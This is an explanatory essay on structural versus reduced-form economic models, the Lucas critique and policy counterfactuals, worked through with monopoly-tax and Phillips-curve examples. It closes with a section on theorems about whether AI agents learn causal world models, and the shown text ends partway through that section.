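# Structural and Reduced-Form Models, the Lucas Critique, and AI World Models

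## Structural and reduced-form models, and what each can predict

In economics, a structural model describes the separate mechanisms that generate the data, such as demand, costs and people's decision rules. A reduced form is the result of solving those mechanisms together. It links outcomes, such as output and price, directly to outside conditions, such as a tax rate. Both kinds of model can fit the same data equally well but can give different answers once a policy changes. Economists have argued since the 1940s about which kind a government needs to predict what a new policy will do.

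Much of the distinction's modern form comes from the Cowles Commission, a research group based at the University of Chicago from 1939 to 1955. Many of the early econometricians, shaped by the Great Depression, hoped to steer the economy with policies that no government had yet tried, so they had to predict a policy's effect from data gathered without it. James Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, credits Jacob Marschak with the clearest statement of the case for structural models. Marschak's chapter "Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction" appeared in the Cowles Commission's *Studies in Econometric Method* (1953).

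A world model is an AI system's learned representation of its environment, which the system can use to predict the results of an action. The Cowles economists asked whether a model that fits records of past events still predicts well when someone does something those records don't include. The same question applies to world models, because developers also fit them to records of past events.

### A tax on a monopolist

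Marschak's test case was a tax on a commodity that had never borne one. A version with a single firm is small enough to solve by hand. Buyers will take Q units at a price of P = 10 − Q. Each unit costs the firm 2 to make, and the government charges the firm a tax of t per unit. The firm's profit is (10 − Q − 2 − t)Q, which is largest where its derivative, 8 − t − 2Q, equals zero. The firm therefore produces

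Q = 4 − t/2

and charges P = 6 + t/2. Those two equations are the reduced form. The structure behind them consists of the demand curve, the unit cost and the firm's rule of choosing the most profitable output.

A forecaster needs none of that structure if the tax will stay where it has always been. Real output would vary around its usual level for many reasons, but the average of past years would still be a good forecast of the next year.

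Suppose instead that the tax has varied over the years and the government is considering a rate of 2. A line fitted to past tax rates and outputs has an intercept of 4 and a slope of −1/2, so it predicts Q = 3. The forecaster can get this right without any theory of demand. Heckman describes evaluating a policy that has already been in place as a table look-up. If the exact rate is new but similar rates have been tried, the forecaster has to interpolate, which requires little more than an assumption about the shape of the line.

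The fitted line does depend on why the tax varied. If the government had raised the tax to 2 only in boom years, when demand had shifted out to P = 12 − Q, output in those years would have been (12 − 2 − 2)/2 = 4. The firm produced the same amount in ordinary years without a tax, so the forecaster would conclude that the tax had no effect on output. Balke and Pearl (1995), in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, state the general condition that past policy decisions must not have responded to the other influences on the outcome. They thought this condition excluded most of the interesting cases, including tax rates and interest rates.

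In Marschak's problem, there has never been a tax. The records contain a single point, output 4 at price 6, so the forecaster cannot fit a slope, and any number of demand curves pass through that point. If the firm's accounts give the unit cost as 2, and the forecaster assumes that demand is a straight line, P = a − bQ, and that the firm maximizes profit, then the firm's best untaxed output satisfies P − bQ = 2. This gives b = (6 − 2)/4 = 1 and a = 10, and the forecast for a tax of 2 is again Q = 3. If the unit cost were 4 instead, the same point would imply b = 1/2 and a = 8, and the forecast would be Q = 2. The forecaster has to know demand and cost, but can then predict the effect of a tax that has never been imposed.

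This calculation also assumes that the firm treats a tax of 2 just as it would treat a rise of 2 in its costs. Heckman argues that forecasting a new policy requires an assumption of this kind. Marschak could forecast the effect of an untried tax because the tax worked through the price of the good, and prices had varied before. When a new policy brings variation unlike any in the past, knowing the structural parameters isn't enough to forecast its effects. Heckman's example is a tax that changes at random in an economy that previously had no uncertainty.

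Finally, suppose the government breaks up the monopoly, so that many firms with the same unit cost compete. Competition pushes the price down to cost plus tax, P = 2 + t, and buyers take Q = 8 − t. At a tax of 2, output is 6, but the old line still predicts 3, even though it fitted the monopoly years perfectly. More data from those years would not have helped, because the line's coefficients depended on the monopolist's output rule, which the reform replaced. The reform did not change demand or unit cost, so a forecaster who knew them separately could have calculated the new output in advance.

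### What the data can settle

The hard part is finding the value of each parameter separately. Economists call this the problem of identification. A parameter is identified if the available data and assumptions determine its value.

Reduced-form effects sometimes reveal a structural one. When the monopolist's tax rises from 0 to 2, output falls by 1 and the price rises by 1. The tax does not shift the demand curve, so the points before and after the change both lie on it, and its slope must be −1. In Heckman's general version, the ratio of two reduced-form effects recovers a structural effect if some outside variable moves the price and has no direct effect on the relation under study. The method of instrumental variables uses this idea.

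The same tax data don't identify the firm's side of the model. Consider a competitive industry that faces the same demand curve but has a rising marginal cost of 2 + Q. Its output solves 10 − Q = 2 + Q + t, which gives Q = 4 − t/2 and P = 6 + t/2, the same as the monopolist's. No amount of tax data can therefore distinguish the two. In 1949 Tjalling Koopmans, another Cowles economist, called such structures observationally equivalent, meaning that they generate the same distribution of outcomes at every value of the outside conditions. Vansteenberghe (2026) quotes his definition in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*. The two structures still predict different effects of antitrust policy. With the tax at 2, introducing competition doubles the monopolist's output from 3 to 6 but changes nothing in the industry that was already competitive.

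Different data could separate the two. If untaxed demand pivoted around the old point to P = 14 − 2Q, the monopolist would cut output to 3 and the competitive industry would stay at 4. Without a change like that, the forecaster has to assume one or the other. Heckman stresses that no one can test an assumption that is just sufficient to identify a parameter, because rival assumptions of this kind fit the same data equally well but imply different explanations of it.

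In *Vector Autoregressions for Causal Inference?*, Edward Leamer (1985) criticises the Cowles programme with a story about a statistician who finds that fires do more damage when more firefighters attend, and recommends closing the fire department. The city hires a series of econometricians to correct the inference. One uses each district's firefighting capacity as a source of outside variation. The next objects that riskier districts build more capacity and prefers property values, and another uses a strike. Leamer objected that the programme required economists to commit fully to assumptions they only half believed. Heckman reports that by the mid-1960s economists widely regarded the programme as an intellectual success but an empirical failure. Simple forecasting models were often better than elaborate structural ones at predicting the economy under existing conditions.

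### Structural for which changes?

Marschak also pointed out that different decisions require different parameters, so not every decision needs a full structural model. A treasury that wants as much revenue as possible from the monopolist needs only the reduced form. Revenue is t(4 − t/2), which peaks at 8 when the tax is 4. An official who wants to know how much a tax of 2 hurts buyers also needs the demand curve. The buyers' surplus, the difference between what they would have paid and what they do pay, is Q²/2, and the tax lowers it from 8 to 4.5. Only an official planning to break up the firm needs to know its costs and how it sets output. Heckman and Urzua, in *Comparing IV with Structural Models*, use the name "Marschak's maxim" for the resulting advice, which is to choose the method that answers a well-posed economic question with the fewest assumptions.

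A policy-invariant parameter is a number in a model that stays the same under a stated class of policy changes, though it may change under policies outside that class. Leamer uses a definition that goes back to Koopmans and Bausch (1959) and Leonid Hurwicz (1962), in which a parameter is structural if it stays the same under every change to the system within a specified family. The monopolist's −1/2 is structural for changes in the tax rate but not for a reform of the market. The slope of the demand curve is structural for both, though it might change if a rival product arrived.

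Economists usually look for invariance in deeper parameters. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) gives as examples the parameters of people's utility functions, the rates at which they discount the future, and production technologies. Even these are invariant only for some interventions. Leamer observes that a suitable chemical can alter tastes and that government policy can alter the pace of technical progress. In *Econometric Causality*, Heckman (2023) gives conditions under which the same regression is structural for manipulations of one variable but not for manipulations of another.

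Reduced forms can therefore support policy prediction, contrary to a common claim, whenever the intervention leaves their coefficients unchanged. Leamer remarks that in those cases one may as well call the coefficients structural. Current work on monetary policy relies on this. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026) draws on results for a large class of macroeconomic models in which a policymaker can find the best policy without knowing the full structure. The policymaker needs only a forecast of the economy under existing policy and the measured effects of past policy shocks, meaning departures from that policy. The results require the shocks to be varied enough that some combination of them can reproduce any path of the policy instrument the policymaker might want. A record with only one or two kinds of shock may well fail this demanding condition.

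Economists still use structural models for policies further from experience. Todd and Wolpin (2023) distinguish evaluating an existing programme, which can use actual variation in the policy, from evaluating an untried one, which depends on structural invariance. *Experimental Design for Policy Choice* (2026) describes parametric structural models as widely used for policies not observed in the data. As Vansteenberghe notes, data from a single policy regime (the rule by which policy is set over a period) cannot establish invariance. Data from several regimes can refute it for the changes that occurred, but it remains a conjecture for all other changes.

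### Autonomy, and the difference between seeing and setting

In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo (1944) had already explained why a relation that fits the data perfectly can still fail when something changes. His example was a car driven along a flat, dry road, with its top speed recorded at each position of the throttle. The resulting relation may be very accurate, and good enough for driving at a chosen speed, but it does not explain how the car works, and it can break down as soon as any part of the car changes. Haavelmo said that such a relation has little autonomy, a term he took from Ragnar Frisch, because it holds only while many other relations hold too. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a great deal of autonomy, because they describe some parts of the car whatever happens in the others.

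Haavelmo then put the point in equations. A system of several relations can be solved so that each outcome depends only on outside conditions, and the solved system describes the data exactly as well as the original. If one of the original relations is replaced, the others still hold, but in general every solved equation changes. The monopoly's break-up, for example, replaces the firm's output rule. Haavelmo offered no mechanical procedure for finding the autonomous relations. He regarded autonomy as a matter of degree, since a deeper system might lie beneath any given one, and he called constructing such systems an art.

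His policy example shows that the error can reverse the sign of a prediction. In a simple model of banking, prices rise when investment, which firms finance with bank loans, exceeds saving. A higher bank rate discourages investment and encourages saving, so holding the rate above its normal level makes prices fall. But suppose that for some years the banks raise their rate whenever investment exceeds saving. The price level and the bank rate then rise together, in fixed proportion, and an observer might wrongly expect a higher rate to raise prices.

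The computer scientist Judea Pearl later gave this distinction a notation, and in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (2014) he traced the idea back to Haavelmo. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of an outcome Y among cases in which X happened to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)), which uses the do-operator, is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x. To compute it, one replaces the equation that normally determines X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Setting X this way is an intervention, which means an outside change that sets a variable or replaces a mechanism, as opposed to an observation of the variable's value.

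The untaxed monopolist shows the difference. In ordinary years demand is P = 10 − Q, and the firm sells 4 units at a price of 6. In boom years demand is P = 12 − Q, and it sells 5 units at a price of 7. An analyst who sees a price of 7 in the records should therefore expect sales of 5. But if the government sets the price at 7 in an ordinary year, buyers take only 3 units, because the higher price no longer reflects stronger demand. Balke and Pearl add random disturbances in their example of a coffee market, where the average price is $5 and average demand is 10 units. Expected demand is 9.66 units if an analyst observes a price of $7, and 6.40 if the government imposes that price.

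For the monopolist's tax, observing a rate and setting it lead to the same prediction as long as past tax rates moved independently of demand, which is why the fitted line gave the right answer. Not all economists have adopted Pearl's tools. Heckman and Pinto, in *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*, argue that the do-calculus, Pearl's rules for working with such expressions, has limitations in identifying economic models. The dispute is about the formal methods, and both sides say their work builds on Haavelmo's.

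The two figures can differ even if nobody in the coffee market anticipates anything. Balke and Pearl point out that the same gap occurs in physical systems, and they distinguish it from the problem Robert Lucas raised in 1976, in which people learn of a policy and change their behaviour in response.

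## The Lucas critique: how people's responses change a fitted model

The government that broke up the monopoly replaced the firm's output rule directly. A government can also change people's decision rules just by changing its own behaviour. Firms and households base many decisions on forecasts of taxes, prices and interest rates, and when the policy behind those variables changes, sensible people revise both their forecasts and their decisions. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that the large statistical models of the day left this response out, so their simulations of alternative policies were of no use to governments, however well the models forecast.

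Lucas began with the framework behind those models, which describes the economy by the equation

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t)).

Here y is the state of the economy, x is a set of outside influences that includes policy, e is a set of random shocks, and θ is a list of fixed numbers that economists estimate from past data. To evaluate a policy, an economist feeds a planned path of x into F and calculates the path of y. Comparing two policies this way makes sense only if F and θ are the same under both.

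But F and θ summarise people's decision rules, such as how much households spend out of a given income. To work out the best rule, people need some view of how future taxes or prices will behave. Holding F and θ fixed while x varies therefore means assuming that people keep their old view of x after x starts to behave differently.

One of Lucas's examples was consumption. Suppose households spend 90% of what they regard as their permanent income. Their income has changed for both permanent and temporary reasons, so they treat only part of any rise as permanent, and an equation fitted to their behaviour shows spending catching up with income gradually. The government announces a permanent supplement of $100 a year. Households know it will last and spend $90 more at once. If they discount the future by a factor of 0.95 and have been giving the latest year a weight of 0.4 when estimating their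 permanent income, the fitted equation predicts a rise of only $39 in the first year and $59 in the second. The error fades in this case, but Lucas showed that it can persist indefinitely if the supplement keeps growing.

### Why good forecasts were no defence

The model builders had a good record of short-term forecasting. Within their framework, this was a strong argument for trusting their long-run simulations, because small shocks make both next quarter's forecast and the long-run simulation accurate.

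Lucas answered that forecasters did not work within that framework in practice. They ignored data from before 1947 and kept re-estimating their equations. If an equation's predictions had been too high for several quarters, they lowered its intercept. These habits make sense if θ drifts. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had modelled this drift as a random walk, with θ taking a small random step each period. A forecaster who keeps updating the estimate of θ stays close to its current value, so the short-term forecasts are good. But the steps accumulate, and the variance of θ's movement over 100 quarters is 100 times its variance over one. A model can therefore forecast the next quarter well and still be useless for judging what a policy will do over decades.

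Lucas thought that some of the drift came from people adapting to changes in policy. They usually adapt slowly, so forecasters could keep up. But an explicitly temporary income tax surcharge would make even a short-term forecast wrong, because households would know that their long-term income had hardly changed and would immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income.

Lucas did not present the argument as new. He credited Frank Knight, John Muth and Milton Friedman, and noted in a footnote that Marschak's 1953 chapter and Jan Tinbergen's work had anticipated most of his criticisms. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) traces the methodological part of the argument back to Frisch's idea of autonomy.

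### The Phillips curve

The Phillips curve is the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high, which was clear in the data up to the late 1960s. The main forecasting models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Ljungqvist (2018), in *Lucas Critique*, calls this inference a classic example of the fallacy. Lucas built a small model in which the pattern appears in the data but a government can't exploit it.

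Each seller in the model sees the price of its own good but not the general price level. It wants to produce more when its price has risen relative to other prices, but not when all prices have risen together. The general price level varies around its expected value with variance σ², and prices in individual markets vary around the general level with variance τ². A seller whose price is unexpectedly high attributes a share

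θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²)

of the surprise to its own market and the rest to general inflation. (Lucas reuses the letter θ, which here is a single number.) The seller then raises output by β per cent for each percentage point it attributes to its own market. If the surprise was really general inflation, all sellers make the same mistake, and

output above trend = θβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

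Let β = 2 and τ² = σ² = 1. Then θ is 1/2 and the slope θβ is 1. If people expect inflation of 2%, output is at trend when inflation is 2% and 1% above trend when inflation is 3%. An economist who fits a line to data from such years finds that output above trend equals inflation minus 2, and this line stays the same as long as policy doesn't change.

The government now raises average inflation to 6%, and the fitted line predicts that output will be 4% above trend. Output does rise while the inflation is still a surprise. Once people expect 6%, the average surprise returns to zero and average output returns to trend. The intercept of the line has moved from −2 to −6.

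The slope can change too. If the new policy also makes inflation more erratic, raising σ² to 9, θ falls to 1/10 and the slope falls to 0.2. Sellers have learned that an unexpectedly high price nearly always reflects general inflation. A surprise of 3 points, which used to raise output by 3%, now raises it by 0.6%.

Economists had simulated the major models to test whether permanently higher inflation raises output, and all the models implied that it does. Lucas showed that such tests can find a lasting gain where none exists. Suppose half of each year's inflation tends to carry over into the next, and people know this. If each point of unexpected inflation raises output by 1 per cent, the fitted equation has a coefficient of 1 on this year's inflation and −1/2 on last year's. The coefficients add up to 1/2, which looks like a lasting gain of half a per cent of output for each point of inflation,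 but the true lasting gain is zero because people would come to expect the higher inflation.

American inflation reached 12% at the end of 1974 and unemployment reached 9% soon afterwards, a combination inconsistent with the old curve. This seemed to support Lucas, but the curve could have failed for reasons other than changing expectations. Goutsmedt and colleagues recount that Keynesian model builders such as Lawrence Klein, Alan Blinder and Otto Eckstein looked for the effects of changes in policy regime and generally concluded that other factors explained what happened in the 1970s.

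### A temporary tax credit

Lucas used an investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new equipment, to show how large the errors could be. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the credit's effect on investment with a method that implicitly treated every tax change as permanent, although governments often use such credits as a temporary stimulus.

In this example, a machine costs $100 and loses 15% of its value each year, the firm pays 14% for its capital, and the credit is 10%. (The size of the credit and the tax on profits, which is left out here, don't affect the comparison.) Without any credit, the firm pays $114 in price and interest and can sell the machine for $85 after a year, so a year's use costs $29. With a permanent credit, the firm pays only $90, or $102.60 with interest, but the used machine sells for only $76.50 because its buyer could get the credit on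 a new one. A year's use then costs $26.10, a saving of just $2.90.

If the credit is about to end, the firm still pays $90 but can resell at the full $85, so the cost falls to $17.60. If firms expect a credit next year that isn't available now, they wait, because by buying today they would risk a loss on resale. Desired capital in Lucas's model changes in proportion to this cost, which gives the following effects.

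| What firms expect of the credit | Cost in a year without it | Cost in a year with it | Effect on desired capital, relative to a permanent credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never offered, but permanent once offered | $29.00 | $26.10 | 1 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | $30.70 | $17.60 | about 4.5 |
| Offered often, but never for two years running | $37.50 | $17.60 | about 7 |

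Lucas thought the middle case was more realistic. The figures compare years with and without the credit under an established policy that firms understand, on the assumption that firms adjust their capital fully within a year. He expected slower adjustment to reduce the ratio somewhat, but still thought the true stimulus might be several times the Hall–Jorgenson estimate.

### Modelling the decisions

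Lucas's remedy was to treat a policy as a rule with parameters λ and to estimate how people's behaviour depends on λ. The fixed θ in F becomes a function θ(λ). In the Phillips curve example, β reflects sellers' tastes and technology and τ² reflects conditions in individual markets, and Lucas saw no reason for either to change with demand policy. Only σ² and expected inflation depend on the policy. The slope is 2/(1 + σ²), and an economist who knows β and τ² can calculate it for a policy that no government has tried.

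The calculation needs an assumption about what people expect. Muth had proposed rational expectations, the assumption that people's forecasts match the probabilities the model implies. In the example, this means sellers know the true σ² and average rate of inflation.

An obvious objection is that real people don't know what policy rule they face. Lucas replied that an economist can predict people's responses only when both share the same view of the policy. He was not assuming that anyone could understand a policy instantly. He therefore accepted that no model could ever forecast the effects of a series of unannounced, improvised decisions. Even for the actual American tax credit of 1962, he thought it might be impossible to work out what rule firms had believed they faced. Klein wanted to study empirically how people form expectations rather than assume the answer.

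Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models apply Lucas's remedy to a whole economy. Their builders specify preferences, technology, random shocks and the policy rule, and derive the economy's path from them. Michael Woodford's 2003 book on monetary policy gives the Lucas critique as one of two reasons for building models on individual optimization. But as Goutsmedt and colleagues note, economists still dispute whether standard parts of these models are invariant to policy. One is Calvo pricing, which assumes that a fixed share of firms can change their prices each period. Firms would surely reprice more often if inflation rose to 50%, so the share can't be invariant to every policy. A defender can answer that the share may still be nearly constant while inflation stays between 1% and 4%, which is all many policy questions require.

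### Can the data support the remedy?

In *Macroeconomics and Reality*, Sims (1980) attacked the assumptions economists used to identify their structural models, for example that a variable affected supply but not demand, or spending but not saving. He called the identification "incredible". A household chooses its spending, saving and working hours together, so anything that affects one should in principle affect them all.

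Expectations make it harder to identify a demand curve. Weather in Brazil can shift American demand for coffee as well as supply, even though it has no effect on Americans' taste for coffee. Americans who read about a Brazilian frost may stock up before the price rises. Sims acknowledged that rational expectations offers a solution. If the weather affects demand only through the best available forecast of the price, the economist can calculate that effect and still identify the demand curve.

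Sims thought this solution was fragile. He described a firm that must hire one period ahead, finds it costly to adjust its workforce, and faces shifts in demand that nobody can predict. Its forecast of demand never changes, so its hiring never changes, and no amount of data on the firm will show how it would respond to a predictable shift. An economist can learn how people respond to forecasts only from data in which the forecasts varied a good deal.

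He proposed vector autoregressions (VARs) as an alternative. A VAR predicts each variable from the past values of all of them and imposes very little theory. According to Christiano (2012), Sims intended VARs for forecasting, designing and evaluating economic models, and evaluating policies. Using them to evaluate policies seems to conflict with Lucas's argument. But Sims held that the existing large models were already useful for policy analysis despite their bad identification, and later work on small policy changes helps explain how they could be.

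Two decades later Heckman judged the structural approach's empirical record to be "at best, mixed". Neither microeconomic nor macroeconomic data had yielded many stable structural parameters, and few economists found the estimates credible. Some turned to calibration, which sets a model's parameters from simple averages or from studies of individual households and firms, though critics objected that these numbers came from settings unlike those in the model. Heckman regretted that the failures had led more often to calls to abandon structural models than to better ones. VARs fitted the data more closely but were hard to interpret economically, and researchers who relied on natural experiments mostly evaluated existing policies and thought it impossible to predict the effects of untried ones.

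In *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) directly tested the remedy of building models on optimizing behaviour. If such models contain policy-invariant parameters, their coefficients should stay the same when monetary policy changes, while those of purely statistical models should shift. They used American data from 1966 to 1997, which span the Federal Reserve's change of policy in October 1979. Their forward-looking model derived inflation and output from optimizing behaviour with rational expectations, and their backward-looking model used only past values.

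The forward-looking model followed Lucas's remedy but showed stronger evidence of instability than the backward-looking model. A test for a break in 1979 gave the backward-looking model a p-value of 0.35, so shifts as large as those observed would not be unusual even if its coefficients had never changed. The p-value for the forward-looking model was about 10⁻¹⁴. A version that allowed for persistent shocks still failed the test, with a p-value of 0.0015. The forward-looking equations also fitted the data far worse.

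This evidence is weaker than it looks. The simplest forward-looking model failed only because its intercepts shifted, and when Estrella and Fuhrer estimated the date of the break from the data, the backward-looking model failed too, with a p-value of about 0.02. Its stability around 1979 could mean that people form expectations by looking back, or that the change in policy was too small to matter. The tests do show that deriving a model from optimizing behaviour doesn't make its parameters invariant. Such a model may misdescribe what people want or how they forecast. Estrella and Fuhrer concluded that economists should test any model for stability before using it to analyse policy.

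### Policies too small to change behaviour

A central bank can raise its interest rate by half a point without adopting a new rule. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, asked how far a bank can depart from its usual behaviour before people conclude that the rule has changed. They divided a policy's impact into direct effects, which occur while people believe the old rule is still in force, and expectations-formation effects, which occur when people revise that belief. Lucas's argument concerns only the expectations-formation effects.

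In Leeper and Zha's model, money growth follows one of two regimes, which average about 3% and 13% a year. People see the growth of money but not the regime, and they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Leeper and Zha compared two expansions of the same total size. The first added two-thirds of a standard deviation to money growth every month for four years. People's confidence that the low-growth regime was still in force fell from 98% to 4%, and their revised expectations reduced output by nearly 4%, cancelling the direct gain. The second added eight standard deviations a month for four months and then stopped. People briefly believed that the regime had changed but soon returned to their old view, and after four years the effect of expectations was close to zero. A small, persistent change in policy can therefore make a fitted model's predictions less accurate than a large, brief one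 does.

Leeper and Zha's test divides the predicted direct effect of a policy by that effect's usual standard deviation. A result near 2 or above is a warning that people may start to doubt the regime. They applied the test to a VAR of the American economy as of September 1990, when the Federal Reserve's main interest rate was 8.20%. Holding the rate there for four years would have produced a value of 7 for output, so the VAR's forecast for that policy could not be trusted. A four-month tightening to about 8.95% counted as modest, with no value above 1.5, but it would have raised the probability of a recession in 1991 to 53%, compared with 27% under the path the Federal Reserve actually followed.

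The test works less well if people already doubt the regime, since even a small action may then change their minds. Economists still use the approach, but cautiously. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, warns that the method is least reliable when the surprises are large, persistent and all in one direction. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, calculated the best path for American interest rates from 2006. The path required large surprises for several quarters in a row, and they acknowledged that the public was unlikely to keep being surprised.

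### Predicting a new rule from past policy shocks

Economists can use the measured effects of past policy shocks both to find the best policy and to predict the effects of a new rule. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, give two conditions for this. First, private behaviour must depend on policy only through the current and expected future path of the policy instrument, such as the interest rate. People then respond the same way to a given expected path whether it comes from a new rule or from departures from the old one. Second, the private side of the economy must be approximately linear, so that effects add up.

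A one-period example shows the method. Suppose the central bank's rule is to raise its interest rate by one point for each point of inflation. Under this rule, a rise in firms' costs pushes inflation and the interest rate up by 2 points each and lowers output by 2%. Past data also show that a policy shock of size 1 raises the rate by 0.5 points, lowers inflation by 0.5 points and lowers output by 0.5%. The bank wants to know what would happen if it raised the rate by three points for each point of inflation. The economist looks for a policy shock of size s that makes the new rule hold:

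2 + 0.5s = 3 × (2 − 0.5s).

The solution is s = 2. Under the new rule, the rate would rise by 3 points and inflation by 1 point, and output would fall by 3%.

When the effects last for many periods, the new rule must hold now and people must expect it to keep holding. The economist therefore also needs measured effects of news about future policy, in principle one kind of news for each future period. An older method by Christopher Sims and Tao Zha used a fresh policy surprise in every period. The new rule then holds as events unfold, but people in the calculation never expect it to, so Lucas's objection applies in full.

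When there are too few recorded shocks to match a new rule exactly, McKay and Wolf look for the combination that comes closest. Using only two shocks, one a brief change in interest rates and the other a more gradual change, they closely approximated several rules for responding to a fall in investment, including one that targets total spending in the economy. They could not closely approximate a rule that holds the interest rate fixed.

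McKay and Wolf's condition holds in many of the DSGE models that central banks and academics use, but Lucas's Phillips curve model violates it. Sellers in that model use the variance of inflation to interpret the prices they see, so a policy that changes this variance also changes how they respond to a given price. McKay and Wolf also caution against applying the method to a change in the inflation target, because their linear approximation describes fluctuations around a fixed long-run average, which would change if policymakers raised average inflation from 2% to 6%.

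## Whether trained AI models learn causal structure

An economist who builds a structural model writes down the mechanisms first and then estimates their parameters. AI developers mostly skip the first step and train a general-purpose network to pick up whatever regularities in the data help it predict or act. The network may learn the mechanisms, or only a reduced form that holds under the training conditions. Theorists have worked out what an agent must have learned if it performs well enough, and experimenters have tested what particular models learned.

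### Good decisions under many interventions

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Regret is how much worse the agent does than the best possible policy. The agent knows which intervention has occurred, but it can't retrain afterwards.

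The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent's best choice switches. Suppose an agent decides each morning whether a shop should stock umbrellas. Stocking them earns 1 if it rains and loses 1 if it stays dry, and not stocking them earns 0. It rains on 20% of all days, but on 80% of the days when the shop's barometer reads "low". Now someone forces the barometer's needle to "low". The chance of rain is still 20%, so stocking umbrellas would earn 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. An agent that has learned only the correlation will stock them because it puts the chance of rain at 80%.

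An investigator can find out exactly what chance of rain, p, the agent's choices imply. With probability q, someone only forces the needle to "low". With probability 1 − q, someone forces the needle and also makes it rain. The expected payoff from stocking umbrellas is

q(2p − 1) + (1 − q),

which is zero when q = 1/(2 − 2p). If p is 0.2, the best choice switches at q = 0.625. The investigator raises q from 0, sees the agent stop stocking umbrellas at 0.625, and solves for p. If the switch comes at the same point when the needle is forced to "high", then moving the barometer does not change the chance of rain.

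The investigator can repeat this for other variables to recover every causal link that affects the agent's payoff. The estimates are less precise when the agent is less reliable. If its regret can be as high as 0.1, it might switch anywhere between 0.56 and 0.69, which only places p between 0.11 and 0.27. When regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it. The investigator may also miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can find low-regret policies.

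The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent must do well under all mixtures of "local" interventions, which fix or shift a variable without regard to the values of the others. These interventions must cover every variable in the environment, including all common causes. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, and the investigator must know the agent's payoffs. The theorem also excludes a negligible set of finely balanced environments. The agent's decision must not affect the environment, just as stocking umbrellas doesn't affect the weather. Image classification meets this condition, but most control problems don't. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to those control problems, because the condition mainly simplifies the proof.

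None of this makes a causal model easier to learn. If the training data don't identify the model, an agent can't learn it from them, so it can't be relied on to have low regret. For example, tax data could not distinguish the monopolist from a competitive industry with rising costs. An agent trained only on those data might correctly guess the effect of a break-up, but the guess would come from its built-in assumptions. A larger network or more data of the same kind would not help it distinguish the two cases.

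### Goals that take many steps

In a later theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the agent's actions do affect the environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. The agent is competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

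Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability P. The investigator gives the agent the goal of pressing the button 100 times and finishing with either at most r openings or more than r. The agent's actions show which of the two it is pursuing. A good agent aims for more than r openings when r is small, and switches to aiming for at most r when r is near the median number of openings. If the agent switches at r = 30, the investigator can infer that P is about 0.3.

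The estimate P̂ obtained in this way satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0, the error is at most about 0.07. The limit rises to 0.10 if the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, and to 0.22 if the agent is perfect but its goals have at most 11 steps. An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore have learned an accurate model, even if it often fails. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.01 and n is 101, the error can be as large as 0.014, which is more than P itself, so the agent may not have learned that the event is possible.

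Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals of every length, so they didn't meet the theorem's condition. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

An agent that pursues only immediate goals doesn't need such a model. To reach a state on the next step, it only needs to know which action is most likely to get there, not how likely that action is to succeed. It makes the same choice whether two actions have a 90% and a 10% chance of reaching the state or a 51% and a 49% chance. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the size of the transition probabilities.

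### How far the theorems reach

Both theorems apply only to agents that perform well across the whole range of interventions or goals the theorems specify. Nobody has shown that any existing system does this, and a high score on a familiar set of tasks is not enough, so the theorems don't show that any existing system has learned a causal model. "Learned" here means only that an investigator could extract the model from the agent's choices. The agent need not use it to plan.

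The two theorems also concern different kinds of model. The transition model in the 2025 theorem gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. If two variables change together, it gives their joint probability but not which one affects the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs more causal knowledge to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in the same one. A transition model can therefore be a reduced form. An agent that sets the monopolist's tax could use Q = 4 − t/2 to hit any revenue target the market allows, but would still predict the wrong output if the monopoly were broken up.

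Lucas's problem falls outside both theorems. The 2025 theorem assumes fixed transition probabilities, but in his Phillips curve example they depend on what people expect. Even an agent that had learned the relation between inflation and output perfectly would be wrong about it once its own change in policy altered those expectations. Counting expectations as part of the state might make the probabilities fixed again, but the theorem also requires the agent to observe the whole state, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. The 2024 theorem doesn't apply because the government's own decisions change how people behave.

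### A transformer that predicted orbits

Many AI models are trained only to predict recorded data, and neither theorem establishes what such a model has learned. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model on the motion of planets. Kepler's ellipses, in effect a reduced form, predict where a planet will go, but Newton's law of gravity explains the path and also applies to other problems.

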